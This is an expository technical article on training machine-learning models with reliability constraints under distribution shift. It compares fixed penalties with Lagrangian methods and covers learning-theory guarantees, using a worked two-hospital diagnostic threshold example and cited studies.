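# Training with reliability constraints when data change: formulations, guarantees and costs

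## What does it mean for a model to be reliable when its data change?

A machine-learning model is a function that turns an input, such as a scan, into an output, such as a diagnosis. Training uses examples to set the function's adjustable numbers, called parameters. Besides being accurate overall, a model often has to meet a stated requirement, such as missing at most 5% of the patients who have a disease. Its developers can check the requirement on the data they have, but another hospital or make of scanner may produce different data, on which the model may no longer meet it. Constrained training makes the requirement part of the training problem. Researchers then try to prove to what extent the trained model meets it, both on data like the training examples and on data unlike them.

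### Training, risk and domains

A training example pairs an input, x, with a label, y, which is the correct answer. A loss function assigns a number to each answer the model gives; the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, developers look for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the examples. They use that average only as an estimate of the risk, which is the expected loss over the whole distribution that produced the examples and the quantity they want to keep low. With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the chance of an error on a new example from that distribution.

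Risk is defined for a particular distribution. In-distribution data come from the same distribution as the training examples. Shifted data, which many papers call "out-of-distribution", come from any other distribution, and the difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. Without further assumptions, a low risk on in-distribution data implies nothing about the risk on shifted data.

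Distributions often shift because data come from different sources. A domain is one such source, with its own distribution. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) uses cell images as its running example, with each hospital as a domain. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) uses wildlife photographs, with each camera trap as a domain. A model has a separate risk in each domain. It is trained on data from a few domains but will be used in others, and no method can handle every conceivable domain, so any guarantee needs an assumption about how domains may differ.

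### Covariate, concept and semantic shift

The distribution of input-label pairs has two parts: how often each input occurs, p(x), and the label rule, p(y|x), which gives the probability of each label for a given input. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states the rule as a probability because noisy labels and unobserved causes are common. When each input has only one right label, the rule gives that label probability 1.

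Under covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes but the label rule does not. The hospitals in the cell-image collection use different stains and lighting, so their images differ, but whether a cell is cancerous does not depend on the stain. The same rule is therefore correct at every hospital, though the model may have learned it badly for inputs that were rare in training.

Concept shift is a change in how labels depend on inputs, so that the same input now has a different label, or the same label with a different probability. Robey and colleagues cite ColoredMNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits in which the correlation between colour and label varies across domains. More data from the old domain cannot fix this, because a model trained on that data learns a relationship that is wrong for the new domain.

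In semantic shift, a model receives inputs from classes that were absent from training. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, illustrate this with driving. If a model has learned to recognise cars in sunny weather, a car in the snow is a covariate shift, and the model should still answer "car". A deer is a semantic shift. None of the model's labels is correct for it, so the model should reject the input.

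Papers use different names for these changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that computer-vision research often treats a change of concept and a change of semantics as the same thing, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) groups label shift and concept shift under "semantic shift". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines label shift as a change in how common each label is while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. For example, a disease may become more common but look the same. By Bayes' rule, this usually changes p(y|x) too, so the categories overlap.

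The kind of shift a method assumes matters. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in the label rule were the most common. They point out that existing benchmarks implicitly focus on covariate shift, and that findings about which algorithms work can fail to hold when the label rule changes.

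### The forms a requirement can take

The weakest common form of reliability requirement is that the expected value of some loss stay below a stated number. This does not specify how often violations occur or how large they are. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Everywhere Learning* that a model can meet such a requirement while failing systematically in one region of the inputs. The problem is worse with several requirements, because each can hold on average even if no region satisfies all of them.

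A limit per group closes part of that gap. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) reports that large neural networks can be highly accurate on average yet consistently fail on atypical groups, for instance by relying on a correlation that holds for most of the data but not for those groups. In one experiment in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), ordinary training gave an accuracy of 0.55 on average and 0.08 in the worst group. Training to minimize the worst group's loss instead raised these to 0.70 and 0.56.

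Groups are usually parts of the data already collected, whereas a requirement per domain may extend to domains nobody has sampled. Suppose a diagnostic model misses 3% of sick patients at nine hospitals and 40% at a tenth. The average over hospitals is 6.7%, which may look tolerable, but the worst case is 40%. Eastwood and colleagues argue that averages lack robustness and that worst-case training tends to be too conservative, since it guards against outcomes that are unlikely in practice. They propose a requirement that holds with high probability over domains drawn from some distribution. The model's risk must be at most t in a share α of these domains, and training minimizes t. Setting α = 1 gives the worst case. With α = 0.9, the ten-hospital model scores 3% because the requirement leaves out the tenth hospital, so whether 0.9 is acceptable depends on who is treated there.

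A constraint can also hold with high probability over inputs instead of domains. Optimisation researchers call this a chance constraint. Boero and colleagues give portfolio choice as a natural use, because the model there includes a small probability of violation.

The strictest form is a pointwise constraint, which must hold on almost every input. *Everywhere Learning* applies it to credit assignment, among other uses. There, when only an applicant's gender changes, the prediction may change by no more than a fixed amount for each applicant, not just on average. "Almost every" means all inputs except a set that has probability zero under the stated distribution. If that is the training distribution, the constraint does not cover inputs that can occur only after a shift. Covering them requires stating the constraint under a distribution that includes them.

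### The general constrained problem

These requirements differ from the thing a developer wants to optimise. Boero and colleagues separate the objective, which should be as good as possible, from the requirements, which the model has to satisfy, so that a gain in one place cannot pay for a violation in another. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, put both into one general problem:

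$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\theta}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_0}\big[\ell_0(f_\theta(x),y)\big] \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[\ell_i(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le c_i, \qquad i=1,\dots,m, \\
& \ell_j(f_\theta(x),y)\le c_j \ \text{ for almost every } (x,y) \text{ under } D_j, \qquad j=m+1,\dots,m+q.
\end{aligned}
$$

The model f has parameters θ. The top line is the in-distribution risk when D₀ is the training distribution. The middle line contains m constraints on averages, and the bottom line contains q pointwise constraints. Each constraint has its own loss ℓ, distribution D and constraint level c, which the constrained quantity must not exceed.

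Most of the formulation's flexibility comes from the choice of D. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses the constraint distributions to represent subgroups of a population in one application and deliberately perturbed inputs in another. A requirement for each group or domain is written as one middle line per group or domain. A chance constraint on inputs also fits if the loss is 1 when the limit is exceeded and 0 otherwise, and c is the permitted share of violations. A high-probability requirement over domains also needs a distribution over the domains themselves.

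Parameters are feasible if they satisfy every constraint. If no parameters do, the problem is infeasible, and Chamon and colleagues assign it the value infinity. They hold that feasibility often comes before performance, since a classifier that must be fair has no practical use until it meets the fairness requirement, however accurate it is. They trace this idea in statistics back at least to Neyman and Pearson, whose tests cap one kind of error and minimise the other. Much of machine learning instead adds requirements to the loss as penalties with fixed weights, while many constrained methods adjust the weights, or multipliers, during training.

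In practice, developers don't know the distributions in the problem and work from samples of them. To impose a limit at a hospital, they need data from that hospital or an assumption about how it differs from the others.

### Two hospitals and one threshold

In a simple example, a program gives each patient a score, and doctors flag everyone whose score exceeds a threshold t. At both hospital A and hospital B, healthy patients' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Sick patients' scores follow N(2,1) at A but N(1,1) at B. Half of the patients at each hospital are sick. The developers have data only from A, and t is the only parameter they set.

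Φ(z) is the probability that an N(0,1) variable falls below z. A misses a share Φ(t − 2) of its sick patients, B misses Φ(t − 1), and both raise false alarms on a share 1 − Φ(t) of their healthy patients. Because half the patients are sick, each hospital's error rate is the average of its miss rate and its false-alarm rate.

| Threshold | Sick missed at A | Sick missed at B | False alarms at both | Error at A | Error at B |
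|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 50% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 32.9% |
| 0.355 | 5% | 26% | 36% | 20.6% | 31.0% |
| −0.645 | 0.4% | 5% | 74% | 37.2% | 39.5% |

Ordinary training on A's data picks t = 1, halfway between the two curves, where A's error is lowest. At B the same threshold falls at the centre of the sick patients' curve, so it misses half of them.

We now require that A miss at most 5% of its sick patients. This requirement is one middle line of the general problem, where D₁ is the distribution of sick patients at A, the loss is 1 for a miss, and c₁ = 0.05. Every threshold up to 0.355 is feasible, and since A's error grows as t falls below 1, the best feasible choice is 0.355. At that threshold, A's error rises from 15.9% to 20.6%, and more than a third of healthy patients get a false alarm. The program meets the limit at A but still misses 26% of sick patients at B, where we did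 not impose it.

Replacing D₁ with the sick patients at B requires lowering the threshold t to −0.645. The program then misses 5% of sick patients at B, but it flags 74% of healthy patients at both hospitals and is wrong about 37% of all patients at A. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on the use. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* notes that a system for prioritising urgent cases should catch nearly all of them, even if that may mean accepting many false alarms. If the hospitals also required that at most half of healthy patients be flagged, t could not go below 0, and the problem would be infeasible. A better score might separate the groups more cleanly, which changing the threshold cannot do.

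The shift between the hospitals is a concept shift, because a patient with a score of 1 has a 50% chance of being sick at A and a 62% chance at B. The score above which a patient is more likely to be sick than healthy falls from 1 at A to 0.5 at B. Under a pure covariate shift, that threshold would stay at 1, although the share of sick patients below it could still change. B's average score is also lower, so the example does not fit narrower definitions of concept shift that hold the distribution of scores, p(x), fixed. Half of the patients are sick at both hospitals, so this is not a label shift, and no new disease appears.

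In medical imaging, the likely cause has a more specific name, manifestation shift. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, use the term when a disease shows itself differently in the body from one population to another. They add that nobody can correct for it without strong assumptions about the form of the difference. A different scanner would cause an acquisition shift, but that seems a less natural reading here because a new scanner would probably have changed the healthy patients' scores too.

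Thresholds drift in the same way in real systems, usually from mixed causes. In *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system*, Netzer, Eith and colleagues (2023) tested a network from Heidelberg on scans from Düsseldorf, in patient groups where about half had significant cancer. A threshold set to catch at least 90% of cancers at Heidelberg caught 83% at Düsseldorf, and 74% when the researchers favoured a different type of scan sequence for the same Düsseldorf patients. To get back to 90% on the original selection of scans, they had to lower the threshold from 0.18 to 0.12, which gave false alarms for 50% of the patients without significant cancer, compared with 29% at Heidelberg.

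A change of equipment alone can greatly alter a model's performance. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) set the thresholds of three AI systems on images from Philips machines and applied them to images from GE machines. Cancer detection fell by 13% to 33%. Setting the thresholds on GE images and applying them to Philips images raised detection by 11% to 33%, but also raised false positives by 63% to 442%.

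Tuning a model on each site's own data does not necessarily produce a common threshold either. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied a model that scores sepsis risk from 0 to 100 at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it on its own past patients. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare.

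## Why write a requirement as a constraint rather than a penalty?

The usual way to make a model meet a requirement is to multiply the quantity of concern by a fixed weight and add it to the training loss as a penalty. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025; last revised October 2026) argues that this is often the wrong choice when the requirement is non-negotiable.

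Write R(θ) for the risk of a model with parameters θ, G(θ) for the quantity to be limited, such as the share of sick patients missed, and ε for the constraint level. The two problems are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{constrained:}\quad & \min_\theta\; R(\theta)\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ G(\theta)\le\varepsilon \\
\text{penalised:}\quad & \min_\theta\; R(\theta)+w\,G(\theta)
\end{aligned}
$$

The level ε does not appear in the penalised problem. Developers pick a penalty coefficient w, train the model and measure G. If G is too high, or needlessly low, they change w and train again.

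### When the right coefficient gives the same answer

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. A convex function is at its lowest value wherever its slope is zero. Suppose R and G are both convex. Under mild conditions, the constrained optimum θ* satisfies ∇R(θ*) + λ*∇G(θ*) = 0 for some λ* ≥ 0, called the constraint's multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues set w = λ*. The penalised loss is then convex and has zero slope at θ*, so θ* minimises it too, although other parameters may tie with it.

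Hospital A from the previous section has such a coefficient. Its best threshold under the 5% limit on missed patients was 0.355. Minimising the error rate plus w times the miss rate gives a threshold of 1 − ½ ln(1 + 2w), which equals 0.355 when w is 1.32. But the developers could not guess 1.32 from the 5% limit alone. If they try w = 1, the program misses 6.1% of sick patients. If they try w = 2, it misses 3.6%, but it gives false alarms for 42% of healthy patients, compared with 36% at the 0.355 threshold.

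The coefficient also doesn't carry over to other data. If hospital B retrains with w = 1.32 on its own patients, the program misses 3.7% of the sick and raises false alarms for 79% of the healthy. A 5% limit on missed cases would have held false alarms to 74%.

### An example that no coefficient solves

Neural networks are not convex in their parameters, and without convexity there may be no penalty coefficient that gives the solution to the constrained problem. Ramirez and colleagues prove this with a one-parameter problem: minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, where x is between 0 and π/2 and ε is between 0 and 1. On this interval, cos x falls and sin x rises as x grows, so the best x is the largest one the constraint allows, x* = arcsin ε. For ε = 0.6, x* is about 0.64 and cos x* is 0.8.

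The penalised loss is cos x + w sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − w sin x, is negative inside the interval for every w ≥ 0, so the minimum is always at an endpoint. The loss is 1 at x = 0 and w at x = π/2. If w is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the sine is 1 and breaks the constraint. If w is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which is feasible but has the worst possible cosine. If w is 1, the two endpoints tie. Therefore, no value of w gives the constrained solution, x = arcsin ε.

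Even setting w to the true multiplier fails. The multiplier is ε/√(1 − ε²), or 0.75 when ε = 0.6. With w = 0.75, the penalised loss has zero slope at x*, but its value there is 1.25, higher than anywhere else on the interval.

A graph of the trade-off shows why. With the objective on the horizontal axis and the constrained quantity on the vertical axis, each setting of the parameters is a point, and all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on w. Minimising the sum means sliding that line towards the lower left until it is about to leave the set of achievable points. At hospital A the trade-off curve bows towards the origin, so each point on it is the last one touched by a line of some slope. In the cosine problem the curve is a quarter circle that bows away from the origin, so the line always leaves it at an end. Changing w tilts the line, and at w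 = 1 the solution jumps from one end to the other. Degrave and Korshunova (2021) point out in *How we can make machine learning algorithms tunable* that developers generally do not know the shape of their own curve.

### Penalties on the excess alone

The penalty in the example applies to all of sin x, including the part the constraint permits. A developer could instead penalise only the excess, max(0, sin x − ε). With ε = 0.6 and any coefficient w above 2, the minimum is then at exactly x* = arcsin 0.6. Below x* the penalty is zero, so the loss falls as x increases. Above x* the loss again rises and then falls, but at the far end it is 0.4w, which is more than the 0.8 at x*. This is still a fixed penalty, but the argument of Ramirez and colleagues doesn't cover it, because they criticise fixed weighted sums.

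*Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon, 2026) explains that a penalty proportional to the amount by which a requirement is violated can reproduce the constrained optimum with a large enough finite coefficient. A penalty on the square of that amount generally does so only as the coefficient grows without limit. *CSPO* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for a reward), adds that the proportional penalty needs further regularity conditions to reproduce the optimum.

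With a quadratic penalty of (ρ/2)(excess)², the solution to the cosine problem exceeds the limit by roughly λ*/ρ, which is about 0.008 for ε = 0.6 and ρ = 100. This agrees with *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026), which finds that moderate coefficients can work well when the true multipliers are small. When the multipliers are large, developers need a large coefficient, but according to the same paper, very large coefficients make the optimisation numerically unstable.

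### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method keeps the weighted sum but adjusts the weight during training. It starts from a min-max problem:

$$
\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \ R(\theta)+\lambda\,\big(G(\theta)-\varepsilon\big)
$$

For a fixed θ, if G(θ) exceeds ε, the inner maximum is infinite because λ can grow without limit. If θ is feasible, the best choice of λ makes the second term zero and leaves R(θ). The outer minimisation therefore picks the feasible θ with the lowest risk, which solves the original constrained problem whether or not it is convex.

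The order of the two operations matters, because fixing λ first and then minimising over θ brings back the weighted sum. In the cosine problem with ε = 0.6, the best value obtainable in that order is 0.4, while the constrained optimum is 0.8. The difference is the duality gap.

In practice a training program cannot solve either half exactly, so it alternates small steps. The multiplier usually starts at zero. At each update the program measures the constrained quantity, moves λ up or down, and then takes an ordinary gradient step on the model:

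$$
\begin{aligned}
\lambda &\leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta_\lambda\,(G(\theta)-\varepsilon)\} \\
\theta &\leftarrow \theta-\eta_\theta\,\big(\nabla R(\theta)+\lambda\nabla G(\theta)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The η's are step sizes. The λ update is an ascent step, and the slope of the min-max objective in λ is the violation, G(θ) − ε. Suppose the limit is 5% and η_λ is 1. If the model misses 12% of sick patients, λ rises by 0.07, and the next gradient step puts more weight on finding them. If it misses 4%, λ falls by 0.01. The multiplier stops changing when the model is exactly at the limit, or when λ reaches zero and the model still meets the limit. Ramirez and colleagues add that a multiplier that keeps growing often means no parameters can satisfy the constraint.

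### Oscillation and damping

Because λ is a running total of past violations, it reacts late. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting cycle in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*. After a long stretch of violation, λ is large, so the model satisfies the constraint by more than it needs to. λ then takes time to come down, and if it falls too far, the model violates the constraint again. Degrave and Korshunova compare λ to the potential energy of an oscillating system.

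In the cosine problem, the objective is also hill-shaped in x for every fixed λ, so a descent step moves away from x* even at the correct multiplier. When Ramirez and colleagues ran the plain updates, x either oscillated around the solution or got stuck at an end of the interval.

The PI (proportional-integral) controller, a remedy from control engineering, adds to each λ update a term proportional to the change in the violation since the last measurement. If the miss rate has just dropped from 12% to 9%, the added term is negative and λ rises more slowly, or even falls, before the model reaches the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) used a controller of this family because oscillation made agents break their constraints during training. With PI updates, Ramirez and colleagues recovered arcsin ε at all eight levels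 they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

The augmented Lagrangian method, an older remedy, adds a squared penalty on the excess to the min-max objective. Near the solution, the penalty's upward curvature can outweigh the objective's downward curvature. In the cosine problem with ε = 0.6, a penalty coefficient above about 1.95 turns x* from a local maximum into a local minimum. A squared penalty alone would leave some excess, but the λ term keeps pushing against the constraint as the excess shrinks, so none remains.

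*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that the two remedies are nearly the same. For equality constraints, they produce identical sequences of parameters if their coefficients and starting points match. For "at most" constraints, the solutions that each method converges to from nearby are the same. This guarantee is local and assumes one gradient step per multiplier update. Too much damping makes the problem ill-conditioned and can slow convergence, and the right amount depends on the solution, which isn't known in advance.

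Damping can also preserve accuracy. Sohrabi and colleagues trained an image classifier in which each constrained layer could use at most 30% of its connections. With plain updates, the layers ended between 5 and 28 percentage points below that limit, and test accuracy was 84.1%. With damping, they ended within two points of it, and accuracy was 86.2%. Momentum, a standard way to speed up ordinary training, did not prevent the overshoot when applied to the multiplier.

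### What tuning costs in practice

Ramirez and colleagues compared constraints with penalties on a small classification task with 400 points in two equal classes. They used a linear model and required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tested the same grid of 20 values both as penalty coefficients and as step sizes for the multiplier.

| | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian |
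|---|---|---|
| Settings that landed on 70% | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Training accuracy at or nearest the target | 74% | 84% |
| What the other settings gave | near 50% for the 14 smallest, 75% or more for the rest | below 60% for the five smallest |

One of the five penalty coefficients was zero, which is ordinary training. The best coefficient, 2.15, gave a probability of 75%, five points above the requirement, but those extra points lowered accuracy by ten points. A coefficient of 1, the next lowest, gave only 54%. The Lagrangian runs missed the requirement only when the step size was too small for λ to grow enough in the time available.

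This is stronger evidence that a working coefficient is hard to find than that none exists. In all 15 successful runs, the multiplier ended at about 1.83, in the gap between 1 and 2.15. The plain, undamped method reached this value, so a fixed coefficient of 1.83 would probably have worked too. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid might find a working coefficient. They argue that a coefficient may have to be almost exact, while a step size only has to be roughly right.

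Their other test repeats an experiment from *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2022), in which a network that classifies handwritten digits had to use at most 50% of its connections. The researchers started with penalty coefficients of 0.001 and 1, then repeatedly halved the range on a logarithmic scale until the network came within one percentage point of the target. This took seven full training runs, in which the network used 84.5%, 25.3%, 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and 50.5% of its connections.

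It took seven runs to get close to 50%, but the second run already met the limit with room to spare. Its training accuracy was 99.97%, against 99.99% for the last run, which was half a point over the limit. On a harder task the unused capacity might have mattered, as it did for the image classifier of Sohrabi and colleagues.

The Lagrangian method added 5.2% to the running time of the probability task and 1.6% to that of a sparsity task, where a penalised run took about eight minutes. Both differences are similar to or smaller than the variation between runs. Other constrained methods take longer. *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning* (Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 1.3 times the running time of penalised training, a figure that hardly changed between 100 and 9,900 constraints. Even a run that takes 30% longer saves time if it replaces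 several training runs, but a constrained method with its own settings to tune may need several runs too.

### Accountability

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a penalty lets developers trade a hard requirement against performance, and so relax it quietly. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) refer readers to this argument in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*. They also report a similar argument from earlier work on fairness, that penalties make the balance between goals opaque, while using one constraint per goal makes the design easier to understand.

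The argument is right that a constraint is more legible than a penalty. If hospital A's developers raise the limit from 5% to 8%, a regulator can see that they have loosened the requirement. Lowering the penalty coefficient from 1.32 to 0.62 has the same effect, but a regulator would have to retrain or test the model to find that out.

The case for a constraint is less convincing about enforcement. Changing the limit ε in a training script is as easy as changing the penalty weight w. A Lagrangian run can also end with the constraint violated, since the method passes through infeasible parameters and may stop there. Developers who train with a penalty but publish the 5% limit and test the finished model against it are more accountable than developers who use a constraint and publish nothing.

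### Objections and replies

A developer may prefer a smaller model or smoother predictions without having any threshold in mind. A hard limit would then be arbitrary, and Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties in such cases. They also accept that a moderately tuned penalty is often good enough, but not when compliance is non-negotiable.

Instability is a more serious problem, because it affects the cases where they do recommend constraints. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) note in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the effectiveness of these methods depends crucially on the multiplier. Oscillation is widely recognised as a difficulty even with a single multiplier, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Researchers are still proposing new controllers to reduce it,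 for example in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026). Kliachkin and colleagues found no standard method for constrained training of neural networks, and no algorithm with convergence guarantees in the general case.

Ramirez and colleagues reply that these are reasons to improve constrained methods, since a penalised problem is just as non-convex and noisy. One result from Bosák and colleagues fits that reply. They built a small problem around a single ReLU, a unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If the input starts out negative, the objective and the constraint both have zero gradient, so the leading constrained methods never move and never become feasible. But gradient descent on a weighted sum of the two would be stuck at the same point.

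Their experiments on physical equations are harder to dismiss. They trained networks to solve three equations, imposing the boundary conditions either as constraints, with three different methods, or through a fixed penalty. On two equations, the best constrained methods met the boundary conditions almost exactly, while the penalty left large errors there. On the Helmholtz equation, the penalty gave an error of 0.0085 at the boundary and 0.15 inside the region. The constrained methods had smaller errors at the boundary, but their errors inside were above 4,000, so they failed to solve the equation.

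Wiedemann and colleagues come closest to a published reply. They cite the position paper and argue that, with both penalties and Lagrangian methods, later training steps can break a constraint that already holds at some input, because the penalty there is zero and the multiplier shrinks towards zero. They tested this by fitting 100 noisy observations with a curve that must never slope downwards, and repeated the experiment 100 times. There were no violations in 2 runs with a penalty on the excess, 2 with the plain Lagrangian method and 73 with the augmented Lagrangian.

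Most of the violations were tiny, and the test is stricter than a limit on an average because the slope must be right at every point. The penalty's coefficient also rose during training, which makes it a better penalty than the kind Ramirez and colleagues criticise. Still, on this task the plain Lagrangian method had larger and more frequent violations than the penalty. Wiedemann and colleagues' own method, which trains the slope to match a second network whose output cannot be negative, succeeded in all 100 runs. A network that can only represent rising curves also succeeded in all 100 runs, and it fit the data better. Ramirez and colleagues likewise recommend building a requirement into the model where its structure allows.

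The remaining objection is that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues answer that a penalty may generalise no better. That is true, but the developers at hospital A still know only that the limit holds for the patients in their sample. Whether it holds for new patients at the same hospital depends on how many patients they sampled and how flexible the model is.

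## What is guaranteed if the data do not change?

If new patients at hospital A come from the same distribution as the sample, a threshold that misses 5% of the sick patients in the sample should miss close to 5% of the new ones, perhaps a little more, and learning theory bounds the difference.

### A bound on the sum and a bound on each part

For a single threshold fixed in advance, the miss rate in the sample approaches the true miss rate as the sample grows. But training doesn't fix a model in advance. It searches many models and picks one that does well on this particular sample, perhaps by luck. Uniform convergence is the property that covers the whole search. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample average of a loss is within ζ of its expected value for every model in the class at once:

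$$
\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell(f_\theta(x_n),y_n)\Big|\le \zeta(N,\delta)\quad\text{for all }\theta
$$

N is the number of samples, and ζ shrinks to zero as N grows. How fast it shrinks depends on how flexible the class is. A common measure of flexibility is the VC dimension d, the largest number of examples that the models in the class can label in every possible way. For losses between 0 and B, Chamon and colleagues use the bound

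$$
\zeta(N,\delta)=B\sqrt{\frac1N\Big[1+\ln\frac{4(2N)^d}{\delta}\Big]}.
$$

For a threshold on one score, d = 1, and with δ = 0.05, ζ is about 11 percentage points for 1,000 sick patients and 1.3 points for 100,000. Sharper bounds exist for such a simple model. With d = 10,000, however, ζ exceeds 100 percentage points even for 100,000 patients, so the bound rules nothing out. Large neural networks can have much higher VC dimensions, so for them this kind of bound is better evidence of what the error depends on than of its size.

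When developers train with a penalty, they minimise a weighted sum of the risk and the requirement. Classical theory guarantees that this sum will be close to its lowest possible value on new data, but a decrease in one part can still offset an increase in the other. At hospital A with a penalty coefficient of 1.32, the lowest sum is 0.272, at the threshold that misses 5% of sick patients. A threshold of 0.55 gives a sum of 0.279 but misses 7.4%, because a lower overall error rate offsets most of the effect of the extra misses. A guarantee that the sum is within 0.01 of its minimum allows either threshold. To guarantee the miss rate, the developers need uniform convergence for the miss rate itself and must compare it with its own limit.

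### Near-optimal and near-feasible

A class of models is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if some training rule can get as close as desired to the lowest risk in the class, with probability as high as desired, given enough samples. Chamon and Ribeiro extended this to constrained problems and added a C for "constrained". In the later version by Chamon and colleagues, a class is PACC learnable if, for every tolerance τ and failure probability δ, enough samples allow the rule to return a model that satisfies both of these conditions with probability at least 1 − δ:

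$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{near-optimal:}\quad & \big|\,\mathbb{E}_{D_0}[\ell_0(f_\theta(x),y)]-P^\star\big|\le\tau \\
\text{near-feasible:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{D_i}[\ell_i(f_\theta(x),y)]\le c_i+\tau\quad\text{for every constraint } i
\end{aligned}
$$

P* is the optimal value of the constrained problem. The 2020 definition required only that the model be no worse than P* + τ. The two-sided version also excludes models that do much better than P*, which they can do only by violating a constraint.

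A near-feasible model can exceed the limit by up to a tolerance τ. If τ is one percentage point, a 5% limit allows a miss rate of up to 6%. Developers who need a miss rate of at most 5% on new patients can train with a limit of 4%, but at hospital A this raises false alarms from 36% to 40% of healthy patients.

The obvious training rule is to minimise the loss on the sample subject to the constraints on the sample, but this can fail however large the sample is. A counterexample from Chamon and colleagues has two candidate models, with expected losses of 1/16 and 1/8. The better model satisfies two constraints exactly at their limits. On a sample, it satisfies one constraint only if the average of some random noise is zero or less, and the other only if that average is zero or more. The average is almost never exactly zero, so the rule almost always picks the worse model. The counterexample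 shows that the first theorem of Chamon and Ribeiro is not true in general. The theorem states that the rule works for every PAC learnable class with bounded losses, and that the number of samples it needs grows like (d + log(1/δ))/τ², as in unconstrained learning.

Their later theorem avoids such cases by assuming strict feasibility: some model must satisfy every constraint with a margin ξ to spare.

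### The duality gap and its three sources

The Lagrangian method from the previous section works on the dual problem, which looks for the multipliers that make the lowest weighted sum as high as possible. Let D̂* be the dual problem's optimal value when the averages come from samples. The difference between D̂* and P* is the empirical duality gap. For m constraints, Chamon and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − (3m + 2)δ,

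$$
|P^\star-\hat D^\star|\le(1+\Delta)(M\nu+\bar\zeta).
$$

They also prove that, at the best multipliers, at least one model that minimises the weighted sum exceeds each limit by at most that constraint's ζ.

The term ν measures how rich the model class is. Any weighted average of models in the class, or limit of such averages, is within an average distance of ν from some model in the class. M is the fastest rate at which a loss can change with the model's output. A larger network usually reduces Mν, but more data do not, so the guarantee is only "near-PACC" unless ν is zero.

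The term ζ̄ is the largest of the uniform-convergence errors, and it often comes from the constraint with the fewest samples. If a requirement concerns a group that makes up 1% of 100,000 patients, the error for that requirement depends on only those 1,000 patients.

Δ bounds the sum of the multipliers, so it is large when meeting the constraints adds a lot to the loss. Hospital A's multiplier of 1.32 would make the other two errors count 2.32 times. Δ is at most B/ξ, though this limit can be loose. Flagging everyone at hospital A misses nobody, so the margin ξ is 0.05 and B/ξ is 20.

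A larger network lowers ν but usually raises ζ̄, and a stricter limit raises Δ. Chamon and colleagues see scarce data as a reason both to use simpler models and to loosen the constraints.

The margin also depends on the data distribution, which the developers don't know. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, argue that earlier PACC results therefore depend on the distribution even where their definitions suggest otherwise. A class may be learnable under every distribution that leaves some margin, even if no single sample size is enough for all of them.

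The theorem also requires losses that change gradually with the model's output, but the loss in the hospital example jumps between 0 and 1 depending on whether the model misses a patient. In their fairness application, Chamon and colleagues replace this kind of jump with a smooth curve for training.

### Why a rich class can have a small gap

The cosine problem in the previous section had a duality gap because the dual problem in effect allows mixtures of x values, while the original problem requires a single x. Using x = 0 for 40% of the time and x = π/2 for the other 60% gives an average sine of 0.6, exactly at the limit, and an average cosine of 0.4, which is the dual value.

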